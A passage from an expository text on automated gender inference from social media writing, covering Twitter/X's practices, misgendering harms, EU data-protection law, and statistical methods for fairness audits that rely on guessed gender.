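These scores do not show that trans men, for example, share a recognizable way of speaking. All 6,478 of the trans men's segments came from six people, and the researchers divided segments at random between training and test data, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognize those six individuals. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran a separate test of simpler classifiers in which they hid words that were unusually common in one speaker's videos, about 14 percent of the text. The scores fell by about 0.05, but a speaker's sentence structure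 and many favorite topics would have remained. A stronger test would use speakers whose videos were all kept out of the training data, but with only six trans men, we could still learn little from it about trans men in general.

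## Profiling, misgendering and the law

The guesses in the studies described so far were made for research and usually had no consequences for the writers. Twitter also guessed its users' genders and used the results to decide which advertisements and posts to show them.

### From hidden guess to account setting

Twitter had offered advertisers its gender predictions since 2012, but users first saw them in August 2014, when the company opened its analytics pages to everyone. The pages included a bar showing the predicted shares of men and women among an account's followers. Boing Boing (2014) reported that many women were surprised to see 75 to 80 percent of their followers classified as men, even when they did not tweet about technology or other subjects with a mostly male audience. A survey had found about equal numbers of women and men among American users.

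These figures do not show that the predictions were poor. If a program classifies 90 percent of followers correctly, it will report at most 60 percent men when the true split is even, so a reported 75 percent would mean that at least 65 percent were men. That is possible, since Mislove and colleagues had found far more male than female names on American accounts, and Boing Boing suggested that men might follow more accounts. A stronger objection is that the counts of men and women typically added up to nearly all of an account's followers. If Twitter did not guess in uncertain cases, as Underwood had told advertisers, many followers should have been missing from the counts, unless the company had scaled up the numbers from those it could classify.

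In 2017 Twitter began showing users the gender it had assigned to them. Notopoulos, in *Twitter Has Been Guessing Your Gender And People Are Pissed*, described the angry reaction but noted that Twitter let people edit the guess or write in their own gender, whereas Google at the time offered only "male", "female" and "rather not say". Many users did not know about the setting. A non-binary writer for Inverse found it several menus deep, set to "female".

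The practice has continued since Twitter became X. X states that it infers users' interests, age and gender, and that it uses them for advertising, recommendations, account suggestions and ranking posts in the timeline. It draws these inferences from data including public posts, location, cookies, information from advertising partners and the accounts a person corresponds with in private messages, so the text of someone's tweets is at most one signal among many. X also infers a gender for the devices of people who are not logged in, and it lets people view and correct the gender it infers.

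Advertisers on X have fewer gender options than users do. According to X's *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, they can choose "any gender", males or females. X starts with the genders people have entered in their profiles and applies them to similar accounts. Users can correct their label by writing in "non-binary", but advertisers cannot select it. A separate policy, X's *Targeting of Sensitive Categories*, forbids advertisers from targeting people by sexual orientation or by "gender identities other than cisgender".

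### A survey of 109 users

Few outsiders have checked Twitter's guesses against what users say about themselves. Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues did so in *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), using an online questionnaire that they circulated on Twitter for four days in May 2020. It told people where to find the gender listed in their settings and asked whether it was correct. The researchers expected Twitter to mistake gay men for women more often than it did straight men.

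| Respondents | Number | Wrong gender in settings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight men | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Gay men | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Straight women | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| All women | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| All men | 55 | 9 | 16% |
| Non-binary people | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Everyone | 109 | 21 | 19% |

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that Twitter misgendered every non-binary respondent, but their table lists four non-binary respondents and three errors. They describe Twitter's categories as male and female only, so the fourth person may have entered a gender by hand or may have been content with the label.

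The sample is too small to confirm their hypothesis about gay men, although they consider it confirmed. If Twitter were equally accurate for gay and straight men, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in seven. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 45 percent for gay men and from 2 to 25 percent for straight men. A study would need about 70 men in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size. The overall difference between women and men, 18 against 16 percent, is negligible.

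The respondents were also unusual, because they came through the researchers' own networks and people whom Twitter had misgendered had more reason to answer. Not all the correct labels were guesses, because 16 respondents had told Twitter their gender and 61 percent of the sample could not remember whether they had. Without those 16, the error rate is 20 out of 93, or 22 percent. The survey establishes that Twitter's settings contained wrong genders in 2020, but not how common they were or whether the cause was the way people wrote, the accounts they followed or something else.

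### Harms of a wrong guess and of a right one

A wrong guess can hurt the person who discovers it. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, including non-binary people, about software that recognizes gender from images, video or sound. Seven thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better. One of those who thought it would be better said they would conclude that "this machine is stupid". Among the seven who thought it would be worse, some pointed out that they could correct a person but perhaps not a program, and others expected a computer's judgment to feel more objective.

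Most of these answers were about imagined situations, and the interviews did not cover text. A label in an account's settings is also less noticeable than a screen that greets a passer-by as "sir". But the participants' point about correction also applies to guesses made from text, since people cannot correct a guess they do not know about.

Wrong guesses can also exclude people. X shows an advertisement only to accounts that meet all of the advertiser's conditions, so a woman whom X has labelled male will not see a campaign aimed at women. This matters more when the advertisement is for a training scheme or a medical test than when it is for lipstick.

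Other harms occur only when the guess is right. An employer can hide a job advertisement from women only if most of the labels are correct. A correct guess also exposes a woman who posts under a neutral pseudonym to avoid harassment. One participant interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues feared being outed, which could make a transgender person lose a job or put them in physical danger. Others feared that governments would use the technology to track transgender people.

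More accurate programs misgender fewer people but expose more of those who conceal their gender. Suppose 1,000 women conceal their gender, and a program's accuracy rises from 75 to 90 percent. It now mislabels 100 of them instead of 250, and correctly identifies 900 instead of 750. A harasser can also rely more on each label, because fewer are wrong. A coin toss would label about 500 of the women correctly but expose none of them, since nobody could tell which labels were right.

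If a wrong guess does harm *W* and a right one does harm *R*, the average harm at accuracy *a* is

(1 − *a*)*W* + *aR*

and greater accuracy lowers it only when *W* is larger than *R*. That may be true for someone who is open about their gender and is upset by a wrong label. It is false for someone in hiding. For non-binary people, a program with two labels is wrong however accurate it becomes for everyone else.

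### Whether to guess at all

Larson would allow researchers to use gender only where their question requires it. His guidelines draw on the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics under which researchers should respect people's own choices, avoid harming them and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. On this view, asking participants their gender is the "gold standard", because a label that a researcher assigns overrides what people might have said about themselves. Larson makes an exception for studies of how people treat one another. To find out whether a teacher favors boys, for example, a researcher needs to know which pupils the teacher believes are boys.

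Asking people their gender does not remove every difficulty. In one of his studies, Larson gave participants an open text box and received eight labels, which he combined into "Gender F" and "Gender M". He concedes that the result was still two groups, but argues that readers could at least see how he had formed them and object. He also suggests that a marketer interested in independent or athletic customers could look for those traits directly. That argument has some force against X, which already infers people's interests, so a guess about gender helps an advertiser only to the extent that it predicts something those interests do not.

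A reviewer of Larson's article objected that researchers who avoid gender might also stop checking whether their systems treat women and men differently. Larson replied that such checks require gender, so his rule permits them. The rule does not cover how to run one when nobody has asked people their gender, which is a problem for the fairness audits discussed in the next section.

Others object to automatic recognition itself. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examines how researchers use programs that infer gender from faces and recommends alternatives. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, researchers across 58 papers treated gender as binary more than 90 percent of the time and as unchangeable more than 70 percent of the time. In research specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physiological more than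 80 percent of the time.

The last of these criticisms applies less to text, because a program that classifies tweets does not examine anyone's body. The other two still apply, because nearly all the classifiers described earlier had two labels, and a dataset that gives all of a person's posts one label cannot show that the person transitioned during the period the posts cover.

Several of the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed went further and rejected the idea that outward signs can reveal gender, which they regard as internal. One technologist said, "It's not even a matter of adding more categories". Gender can be internal and still be statistically related to how people write, as the classifiers' accuracy shows. But a statistical relationship justifies only a statement about probability, and the entry in a user's settings reads "female", not "female, 80 percent". None of the 13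 participants could think of a benefit to the people whose gender a system would guess.

Social scientists have a better answer than advertisers do, because many of them need only totals, for example to re-weight a sample. A researcher who knows a classifier's error rates can recover the share of women in a group without trusting any single guess. If the classifier labels a share *q* of the authors as women, recognizes a share *s* of the women and mislabels a share *f* of the men, the estimated share of women is

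(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the confusion table at the beginning, *q* was 0.63, *s* was 0.85 and *f* was 0.30. The formula gives 0.33 / 0.55, or 60 percent, which is the true figure. After calculating the total, the researcher can delete the individual guesses.

This answers the objections about exposure and lasting labels, provided that the researcher deletes the guesses and the error rates are the same for the new group. It does not answer the objection about non-binary people, because the formula counts them as women or men. It also does not justify targeted advertising, which needs a separate guess for every account.

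### What other people's messages reveal

The study by Jurgens and colleagues suggests that people who object to such guesses would gain little protection by avoiding writing anything that reveals their gender. Its program predicted a person's gender better from tweets addressed to them than from their own tweets. Besides direct forms of address, messages to men more often contained "team", "coach" and "players", and messages to women more often contained "beautiful", "lovely" and "gift".

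Most of the program's gain in accuracy came from the first few correspondents, and going beyond about 20 added little. Messages from people with closer ties to the user, such as mutual followers, were slightly more revealing. A user has no control over these messages and need not reply to them, since anyone on Twitter could address a public tweet to anyone who had not blocked them.

The study probably overstates the danger to people who hide their gender, because its users had all revealed theirs in their profiles. Everyone who wrote to them could know how to address them, while strangers writing to an anonymous account have less information. Friends who know the person offline could still give away their gender.

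The researchers also simulated a defense in which a user adds new contacts to drown out the revealing messages. They tried several ways of choosing these contacts and measured how many it took before the program did no better than guessing.

| New contacts | Increase needed to reach about chance |
|---|---:|
| Chosen with knowledge of the program's features, to differ as much as possible | 25% |
| People who write to someone of the other gender | 80% |
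| People who write about the most different topics | not reached at 200% |

Someone with 40 contacts would need about 10 new ones in the first case and 32 in the second. The first requires inside knowledge that an ordinary user does not have. The second assumes that a man's correspondents would write to a woman in the same way and just as often, which is unlikely. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that contacts from a distant part of the network might look suspicious. They suggest that a determined user could run fake accounts instead, or choose a neutral username and picture so that people write to them differently.

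With enough new contacts of the right kind, the program began to guess the wrong gender more often than the right one. These wrong guesses hide the user's gender from an observer who trusts the program, but they also misgender the user.

### Rewriting one's own posts

Software can also alter a person's writing to hide their gender, but the evidence on how well this works is mostly indirect. In the study by Sourati and colleagues, language models removed only part of the information about gender from congressional speeches, but they had not been told to conceal it, so a model with that instruction might do better. Tests by Zaman and Garimella and by Khan and colleagues showed that deleting the obvious clues is not enough to hide gender.

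The earlier calculation about gender markers helps to explain why hiding is difficult. If rewriting makes half of the markers uninformative for the classifier in that example, *D*, the separation between women's and men's scores, falls by half and accuracy drops from 79 to 66 percent. But an opponent who trains a new classifier on rewritten texts can make it ignore the useless markers. When a share *s* of the markers survive, the separation is then

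√*s* · *D*

and with half of them left, accuracy recovers to 72 percent. To hold the new classifier to 55 percent, rewriting would have to neutralize about 98 percent of the markers. For the old one, 84 percent would do.

Real markers overlap and differ in strength, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they show why testing a method of hiding gender against an unchanged classifier can make the method look better than it is. Rewriting also doesn't help against the signals X lists besides public posts, or against a language model that looks up a username and finds a first name beside it. A tweet with its slang, jokes and emojis removed may also no longer sound like its author.

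### Inferred gender as personal data

People in the European Union have legal rights over guesses about their gender. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments about someone. A gender that a company infers and attaches to an account is therefore personal data, even if the guess is wrong. The GDPR also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests or behavior.

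The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Gender is not among them, although Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that it is a frequent ground for discrimination. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with these protected kinds of data, but the ban does not cover gender.

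In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court held that data which indirectly reveal something on the list are protected too. For instance, the name of a person's spouse can reveal the person's sexual orientation. A guess about gender could do the same if a company combined it with the gender of the person's partner.

A company needs a legal basis for processing even ordinary personal data. For its inferences about users in the EU and Britain, X relies on "legitimate interests", a basis that does not require consent. The British data protection regulator's guidance says the company must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the person's interests and rights. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, who cite this guidance, doubt that guessing gender is necessary for Twitter. They also think the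 misgendered users in their survey call into question the balance between Twitter's interests and those of its users.

The Court applied a strict version of this test in *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers who bought tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The anti-discrimination association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint. The Court held that a title is not indispensable to a contract for a train journey, since the company could address everyone in neutral terms. The company also could not rely on legitimate interests if it had not told customers what the interest was at the time it collected their data, if it collected more than was strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed its interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination based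 on gender identity.

SNCF Connect asked its customers, whereas X infers their gender, so the judgment does not decide whether X may do so. The same requirement of necessity applies, though the Court has accepted that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. X would find it harder to justify using gender to rank posts, where a user's own activity already shows their interests, than to justify using it for an advertiser who has specifically asked to reach women.

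People also have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. *Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, concerned a transgender man, an Iranian refugee in Hungary, who had asked the authorities to change the entry "female" in the asylum register. They refused because he had not proved that he had had surgery. The Court held that the GDPR entitled him to a correction if the entry was inaccurate, and that accuracy depends on why the authority collected the data. The register was meant to identify him, so the relevant fact appeared to be the gender he lived in. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery.

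If a state may not require surgery before it corrects a person's gender in an official register, an advertising company could hardly justify demanding more than the user's word. X does not ask for proof, but users who want to remove a wrong guess have to reveal the gender they may have wanted to keep private. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues call this a privacy paradox.

The GDPR gives everyone the right to object to a company using their data for direct marketing, including any related profiling, and the company must then stop. Finding the right control takes some care. For example, the setting described in X's *About personalization based on your inferred identity* is for linking a person's browsers, devices and email addresses, and X lists inferences about gender as a separate purpose.

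The regulation applies to researchers as well as companies, although it allows exceptions for research. A tweet is still personal data when it is public. The regulation does not cover purely personal activities. It may therefore not apply to someone who, out of curiosity, gives a language model a stranger's username and asks it to guess their gender, even if a company would have to justify the same guess.

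### The AI Act and text

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that categorize people by using their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It defines biometric data as data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as facial images.

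Gender is missing from this list too, so the ban does not prevent a company from guessing gender, even from a photograph. Tweets are also harder to bring under the ban because their words are not biometric data on any ordinary reading, though the rhythm of someone's typing could be. Even if a court accepted that a habitual writing style is a behavioral characteristic, the ban would apply to guesses about the writer's politics or religion, not gender.

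The Act can still affect gender prediction, depending on how it is used. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These systems include biometric systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics, which probably covers recognizing gender from faces. They also include recruitment systems, such as those that place targeted job advertisements. Because the recruitment category is defined by purpose rather than by type of data, it can include a system that infers gender from tweets to decide who sees a vacancy.

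## Measuring unequal treatment with guessed gender

A fairness audit tests whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a social network's moderation filter removes women's posts more often than men's. The auditor has a large sample of posts and a record of which the filter removed, but doesn't know the authors' genders. So the auditor has a classifier guess each author's gender from their posts, then compares the removal rates for posts by authors labeled as women and as men. The reliability of this comparison depends more on which authors the classifier mislabels than on how many.

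Statisticians call the difference between the two groups' rates demographic disparity. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) expresses it on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal rates. Demographic disparity doesn't account for whether the posts deserved removal. To include that, an auditor can compare error rates instead, such as the shares of women's and men's acceptable posts that the filter removes. Wrong gender labels distort both comparisons in the same way, so the examples below use demographic disparity, which is simpler, and assume one post per author.

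### Random errors shrink the gap

In the simplest case, the classifier's errors have nothing to do with removal. The filter is as likely to remove a post by a woman whom the classifier mislabels as a post by any other woman, and likewise for men. Let *r*ᵂ and *r*ᴹ be the true removal rates for women and men. Let *u* be the share of authors labelled as women who are women, and *v* the share of authors labelled as men who are men. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the two genders:

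removal rate of labelled women = *u r*ᵂ + (1 − *u*) *r*ᴹ

removal rate of labelled men = (1 − *v*) *r*ᵂ + *v r*ᴹ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (*u* + *v* − 1) × true gap

Suppose the filter removes 20 percent of women's posts and 10 percent of men's, women and men are equally numerous, and the classifier labels 75 percent of each correctly. Then *u* and *v* are both 0.75. The filter removes 17.5 percent of posts by people labelled as women and 12.5 percent of posts by people labelled as men. The true gap of 10 points appears as 5 because a quarter of each labelled group is mislabelled.

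The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. Because it never exceeds 1, under this assumption the true gap is at least as large as the measured one, apart from chance error. Finding no gap is less informative, because misclassification makes a true gap harder to detect. When the factor is one half, an auditor needs about four times as many posts to detect a given true gap as they would with correct labels.

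*Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020), a study of the #MeToo movement, provides realistic values. The researchers guessed gender with a neural network that reads the characters in a Twitter user's name, and checked the guesses against the genders users had stated in a survey. The network was right for 90.9 percent of the users it labelled as women and 71.4 percent of those it labelled as men. The factor is 0.909 + 0.714 − 1, or about 0.62, so a 10-point gap would appear as about 6 points.

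That factor applies only to groups with the same mix of women and men as the survey, where the published figures imply that about two-thirds of users were women. The network correctly labelled about 83 percent of each gender, so if women made up only 10 percent of the authors, most of those it labelled as women would be men. The factor would fall to about 0.34, and the same 10-point gap would appear as little more than 3 points.

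### When the filter and the guess use the same words

The assumption of unrelated errors can easily fail in an audit of a text filter, because the filter and the gender classifier process the same posts. Suppose that 75 percent of women and 25 percent of men write in a style S, perhaps one with many emojis and friendly words. The classifier labels everyone who uses S as a woman and everyone else as a man, so with equal numbers of women and men, it again labels 75 percent of each group correctly. The filter does not use gender, but it removes 10 percent of posts in style S and 20 percent of other posts.

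The true removal rates follow from how many women and men use the style:

women: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.5%

men: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

The filter therefore removes men's posts at a rate 5 points higher than women's. But the auditor compares everyone who uses S with everyone who doesn't, and finds removal rates of 10 and 20 percent. The measured gap is 10 points, twice the true one. The classifier is as accurate as in the previous example, where the measured gap was half the true one.

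The classifier's errors are now related to removal. It mislabels the women who don't use S, and the filter removes 20 percent of their posts, compared with 10 percent of posts by correctly labeled women. As a result, the measured gap can no longer be treated as a minimum for the true gap.

The audit also hides what happens to women who write unlike the average woman. Among 1,000 women with one post each, the filter removes 75 posts by the 750 who use S (10 percent) and 50 posts by the 250 who don't (20 percent). Those 50 posts are 40 percent of the women's posts it removes. The audit counts all 50 as men's posts, so removals from the group of women most affected by the filter make the men's removal rate look higher.

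Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give a similar example about loans and race. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood, where 70 percent of applicants are from an advantaged group, and rejects everyone in a poor one, where 30 percent are from that group. The true difference in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who guesses each applicant's race from the neighborhood will find a difference of 100 points, because the lender's decision also depends on the neighborhood.

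An auditor who sees only labels and removals can't tell these situations apart. The three invented filters below all produce the same removal rates, 10 percent for people labelled women and 20 percent for people labelled men.

| What the filter removes | Women's true rate | Men's true rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% of women's posts and 25% of men's, in any style | 5% | 25% |
| 10% of posts in style S and 20% of others | 12.5% | 17.5% |
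| 10% of posts in style S; of other posts, 50% of women's and 10% of men's | 20% | 10% |

The last filter's pattern could arise if women who don't use S often quote abuse they have received and the filter removes those posts. The filter removes women's posts twice as often as men's, but the audit would make it look as if it treats men worse.

The measured figures still correctly describe how the filter treats style S. The mistake is to report a difference between styles as a difference between women and men. An auditor who wants to know whether the filter penalizes a gendered way of writing needs to compare styles, and can do so more directly by varying the wording of test posts. A similar exception applies when people discriminate based on the gender they perceive.

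### A Twitter audit that guessed gender from photographs

In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) tested programs that detect hate speech. They combined labelled tweets from earlier studies in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They had no record of the users' genders, so they estimated them from profile photographs with Face++, a commercial program. They avoided guessing gender from the tweets because any difference between the resulting groups could then come from the text itself.

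To check the labels, the researchers had three people judge the photographs of 50 users in each language. The majority agreed with Face++'s gender label for 94 percent of the English users and between 90 and 98 percent of users in the other languages. The judges saw only photographs, so their answers show how each user looked to them, which the researchers acknowledge is not ground truth.

Huang and colleagues then trained four hate speech detectors. For each one, they added up the absolute differences between each gender's error rate and the overall rate. With two groups, this sum equals the gap between the two groups' error rates. The table shows these gaps for English, in percentage points, and each detector's accuracy.

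| Detector | Accuracy | Gap in acceptable tweets flagged | Gap in hate speech missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 87.4% | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional neural network | 87.8% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Recurrent neural network | 89.8% | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| BERT | 70.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Three of the detectors wrongly flagged one gender's acceptable tweets about 5.5 percentage points more often than the other's. The English test set had about 12,500 tweets, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the measure gives only the size of the gap, so the published figures don't show whether women's or men's tweets were wrongly flagged more often.

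BERT had almost no gap, but it was also a poor detector. Hate speech made up 37 percent of the English tweets, so labelling every tweet as acceptable would have been right 63 percent of the time. A small gap is good only if the detector also works, since one that can barely recognize hate speech may treat women and men alike because its decisions have little to do with the text.

The largest gender gaps were in Polish, where three of the detectors missed one gender's hate speech 27 to 41 percentage points more often than the other's. The Polish tweets came from only 86 users, about a third of them women, and less than a tenth of the tweets were hate speech, so a few people with unusual habits could have produced those gaps.

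Guessing gender from photographs makes it more plausible that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, because the detectors did not process the pictures. If the errors are unrelated and Face++ correctly identifies 94 percent of each gender in English, the factor is 0.88, and the true gap in wrongly flagged tweets is about 6.4 points rather than 5.6. But the errors could still be related to the outcome through race, if Face++ mislabelled Black women more often and the detectors flagged their tweets more often. Face-analysis programs have been less accurate about the gender of darker-skinned people, and annotators are more likely to label tweets in African-American English as hate speech. Huang and colleagues warn that the mistakes of such tools may be unevenly distributed.

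Huang and colleagues also found that, in their English data, a racial slur and a sexist insult were more typical of authors whom Face++ labelled as white. An earlier study that guessed race from tweets had linked the same words to Black authors. Huang and colleagues take this difference as a reason to keep demographic labels independent of the text. It may be one, but the two studies also used different tweets, and mistakes by Face++ could have contributed.

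### Asking some of the authors

The most reliable remedy is to ask a random sample of authors for their gender and calculate the removal rates from their answers. This requires no assumptions about a classifier, and authors can give answers other than "woman" or "man". The sample has to be fairly large. An auditor would need answers from about 800 women and 800 men to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true removal rates of 12.5 and 17.5 percent. If the filter removed only 1 percent of one group's posts and 1.5 percent of the other's, the auditor would need about 7,700 of each.

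The method assumes that people who answer resemble those who don't. People whose posts the filter has removed may be more eager to answer, or may have left the site in anger. An auditor also can't easily reach people with suspended accounts, whose posts the filter may have removed most often.

A smaller sample can still show whether the guesses are safe to use if the auditor checks removed and kept posts separately. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, women wrote 86 percent of the removed posts that the classifier labelled as women's, but only 73 percent of the kept ones. In the example with style S, the share was 75 percent for both. With the filter that removed women's posts for quoting abuse, women wrote 62.5 percent of the removed posts labelled as men's. Overall accuracy would be 75 percent in all three cases, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell which one applied.

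### Correcting the gap or using probabilities

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can reverse the first formula, dividing the measured gap by *u* + *v* − 1 to estimate the true gap. The values of *u* and *v* must come from the population under audit because they change with the mix of women and men, as the #MeToo figures show. The correction also assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to removal.

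*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* proposes using quantification, a family of methods for estimating how common a group is in a set of cases without relying on the label of any one case. The earlier formula for recovering the share of women from a classifier's error rates is a simple example. An auditor could apply it once to the removed posts and once to the kept ones, but would need the right error rates for each set. In the example with style S, the classifier correctly classifies 75 percent of all women but only 60 percent of the women whose posts the filter removed. Using 75 percent for both sets would give a gap of 20 points, four times the true gap.

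Chen and colleagues suggest replacing labels with probabilities. If an author has a 75 percent chance of being a woman, the auditor counts the post as 0.75 of a woman's and 0.25 of a man's, much as a researcher might count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman. With *p* as the probability that an author is a woman, and *y* as 1 for a removed post and 0 for a kept one, the estimated removal rate for women is

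sum of *p* × *y* / sum of *p*

and the rate for men uses 1 − *p* instead of *p*. The next table applies these methods to the first two examples.

| | Errors unrelated to removal | Filter and guess both depend on style S |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | women's rate higher by 10 points | men's rate higher by 5 points |
| Labels, no correction | women's by 5 | men's by 10 |
| Labels, divided by *u* + *v* − 1 | women's by 10 | men's by 20 |
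| Probabilities | women's by 2.5 | men's by 5 |

Dividing by the factor gives the true gap in the first case and four times the true gap in the second. Using probabilities gives a quarter of the true gap in the first case and the true gap in the second. Each method is correct if its own assumption holds, but we can't tell from the measured rates alone which assumption does.

Chen and colleagues prove that the probability method is accurate when, among people with the same evidence, the outcome no longer depends on group membership. For a moderation filter, this means that women and men whose posts look the same to the gender classifier must have the same chance of removal. If they don't, the method misses part of the gap. Let *g* be the gap between women's and men's removal rates among authors who share the same probability *p*, and let *π* be the overall share of women. From their result,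 the estimated gap minus the true gap is

−average of [*p*(1 − *p*) *g*] / [*π*(1 − *π*)]

In the first example, *g* is 10 points at both values of *p*, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1875. The error is −0.1875 × 10 / 0.25, or −7.5 points, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 2.5. In the example with style S, both *g* and the error are 0.

The condition holds automatically if the outcome depends only on information that the gender probabilities are also based on. An auditor of a text filter can give the classifier every word the filter uses, but the probabilities must also be right for each combination of words that affects removal. A classifier that condenses a post into one score for gendered style may give the same probability to a woman quoting abuse and a man writing about football, though the filter treats them differently. For the filter that removed posts quoting abuse, the method would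 show men's removal rate as 5 points higher, when women's was 10 points higher.

### Evidence from mortgages

The choice of method has mattered in American lending, where companies generally may not ask credit card or car loan applicants their race. To look for discrimination, the US consumer finance regulator guessed borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. Its analysis supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics objected that the method exaggerated racial differences, and studies of mortgages, where lenders do record race, found that it tended to do so.

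Chen and colleagues investigated why, using about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race. They guessed each applicant's race from the racial makeup of the neighborhood and compared the results with the true differences in approval rates. Assigning each applicant a single race exaggerated the gaps between white and Black applicants and between white and Hispanic applicants, while using probabilities understated both.

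Hard labels exaggerated the gaps mainly because approval rates were lower in neighborhoods with many Black or Hispanic residents, for reasons related to income and wealth. The guess and the outcome both depended on the neighborhood, as in the example with style S. The probability method missed part of the gap because most people lived in neighborhoods where lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants.

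Leaving out uncertain cases made the exaggeration worse. When Chen and colleagues raised the probability required for a label from 50 to 90 percent, the share of applicants without a label grew from 6.5 to 63 percent, and the estimated gaps moved further from the truth. Stricter cutoffs make individual labels more accurate, as they did for the marathon runners' names, but the people who still receive a label come from the most segregated neighborhoods. An audit of tweets that kept only confident guesses would similarly compare the women and men who write in the most gendered ways.

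The true gap lay between the two estimates for these mortgages, but it doesn't always. In the first example, the true gap is 10 points, while labels give an estimate of 5 and probabilities give 2.5.

### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, asked what an auditor can conclude without any such assumption. Their auditor has two datasets but can't match individuals across them. One contains the decisions and some evidence about each person, such as a surname or a post, and the other contains the same kind of evidence and people's true groups. They prove that, unless the evidence perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, the true gap can't generally be determined even from unlimited data. They therefore regard any single estimate as "fundamentally spurious" and recommend reporting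 every value that fits the data.

The range comes from a simple limit on how much two groups can overlap. Take all the authors with a certain label. If a share *p* of them are women and the filter removes a share *r* of their posts, then the share who are women with removed posts is at least

max(0, *p* + *r* − 1)

and at most

min(*p*, *r*)

In the earlier example, the audit's removal rates were 10 percent for people labelled as women and 20 percent for people labelled as men, and the classifier labelled 75 percent of each gender correctly. Women make up 25 percent of the people labelled as men, so they could have written all or none of the removed posts in that group. The same is true of the group labelled as women. The audit therefore can't rule out that the filter removes 30 percent of women's posts and none of men's, or the reverse.

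More accurate guesses narrow the range. In the next table, the measured rates are still 10 and 20 percent, and the two genders are still equal in number.

| Classifier's accuracy for each gender | Worst case for women | Worst case for men |
|---:|---|---|
| 75% | women's rate higher by 30 points | men's rate higher by 30 points |
| 90% | women's rate higher by 10 | men's rate higher by 30 |
| 95% | no gap | men's rate higher by 20 |
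| 98% | men's rate higher by 6 | men's rate higher by 14 |

The classifier must be more than 95 percent accurate for the audit to establish even which gender's posts the filter removes more often. Few of the text-only results described earlier come close to that. An auditor can narrow the range somewhat by using the classifier's probabilities, since an author's gender is less uncertain when the probability is very high or very low.

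Kallus and colleagues found the same contrast in real data. When they used location or income to infer race in mortgage applications, the ranges were wide, and a mild assumption about how approval rates vary with income narrowed them only slightly. When they used genetic information to infer race in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the ranges were narrow.

The extremes in the table are unlikely in practice, because the filter would have to remove all of one gender's posts within each labelled group before removing any of the other's. An auditor with good reasons to exclude such filters can report a narrower range, as long as readers can see and dispute those reasons. A wide range still shows readers that the data are not enough to settle the question, which a single figure of 10 points would hide.

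### Using guesses to correct a ranking

Some systems use group labels to reduce a gap as well as measure it, so wrong labels affect how the system treats people. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested an algorithm that LinkedIn had developed for recruiters' search results. The algorithm reorders a ranked list so that each group's share of the top places roughly matches its share of the whole list. If women make up 20 percent of candidates, for example, at least two of the first ten should be women.

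Ghosh and colleagues used three public lists: 3,251 chess players, 3,308 founders of American start-ups and 1,115 equestrian athletes. Everyone listed had stated their gender as woman or man, and online workers judged their race from photographs. The researchers reordered each list using these labels, then again using labels that programs had inferred from names or faces. They measured how much attention each group would receive if readers paid less attention to each successive place on the list.

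With the original labels, the algorithm moved women in the chess list up considerably. With labels inferred from names, women received less attention than in the uncorrected ranking. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to highly rated men whom the programs had mislabelled as women. The algorithm counted these men towards the women's share of the top places, so it moved fewer actual women up. One program mislabelled only eight highly rated Asian men, but errors near the top of a ranking have the most effect.

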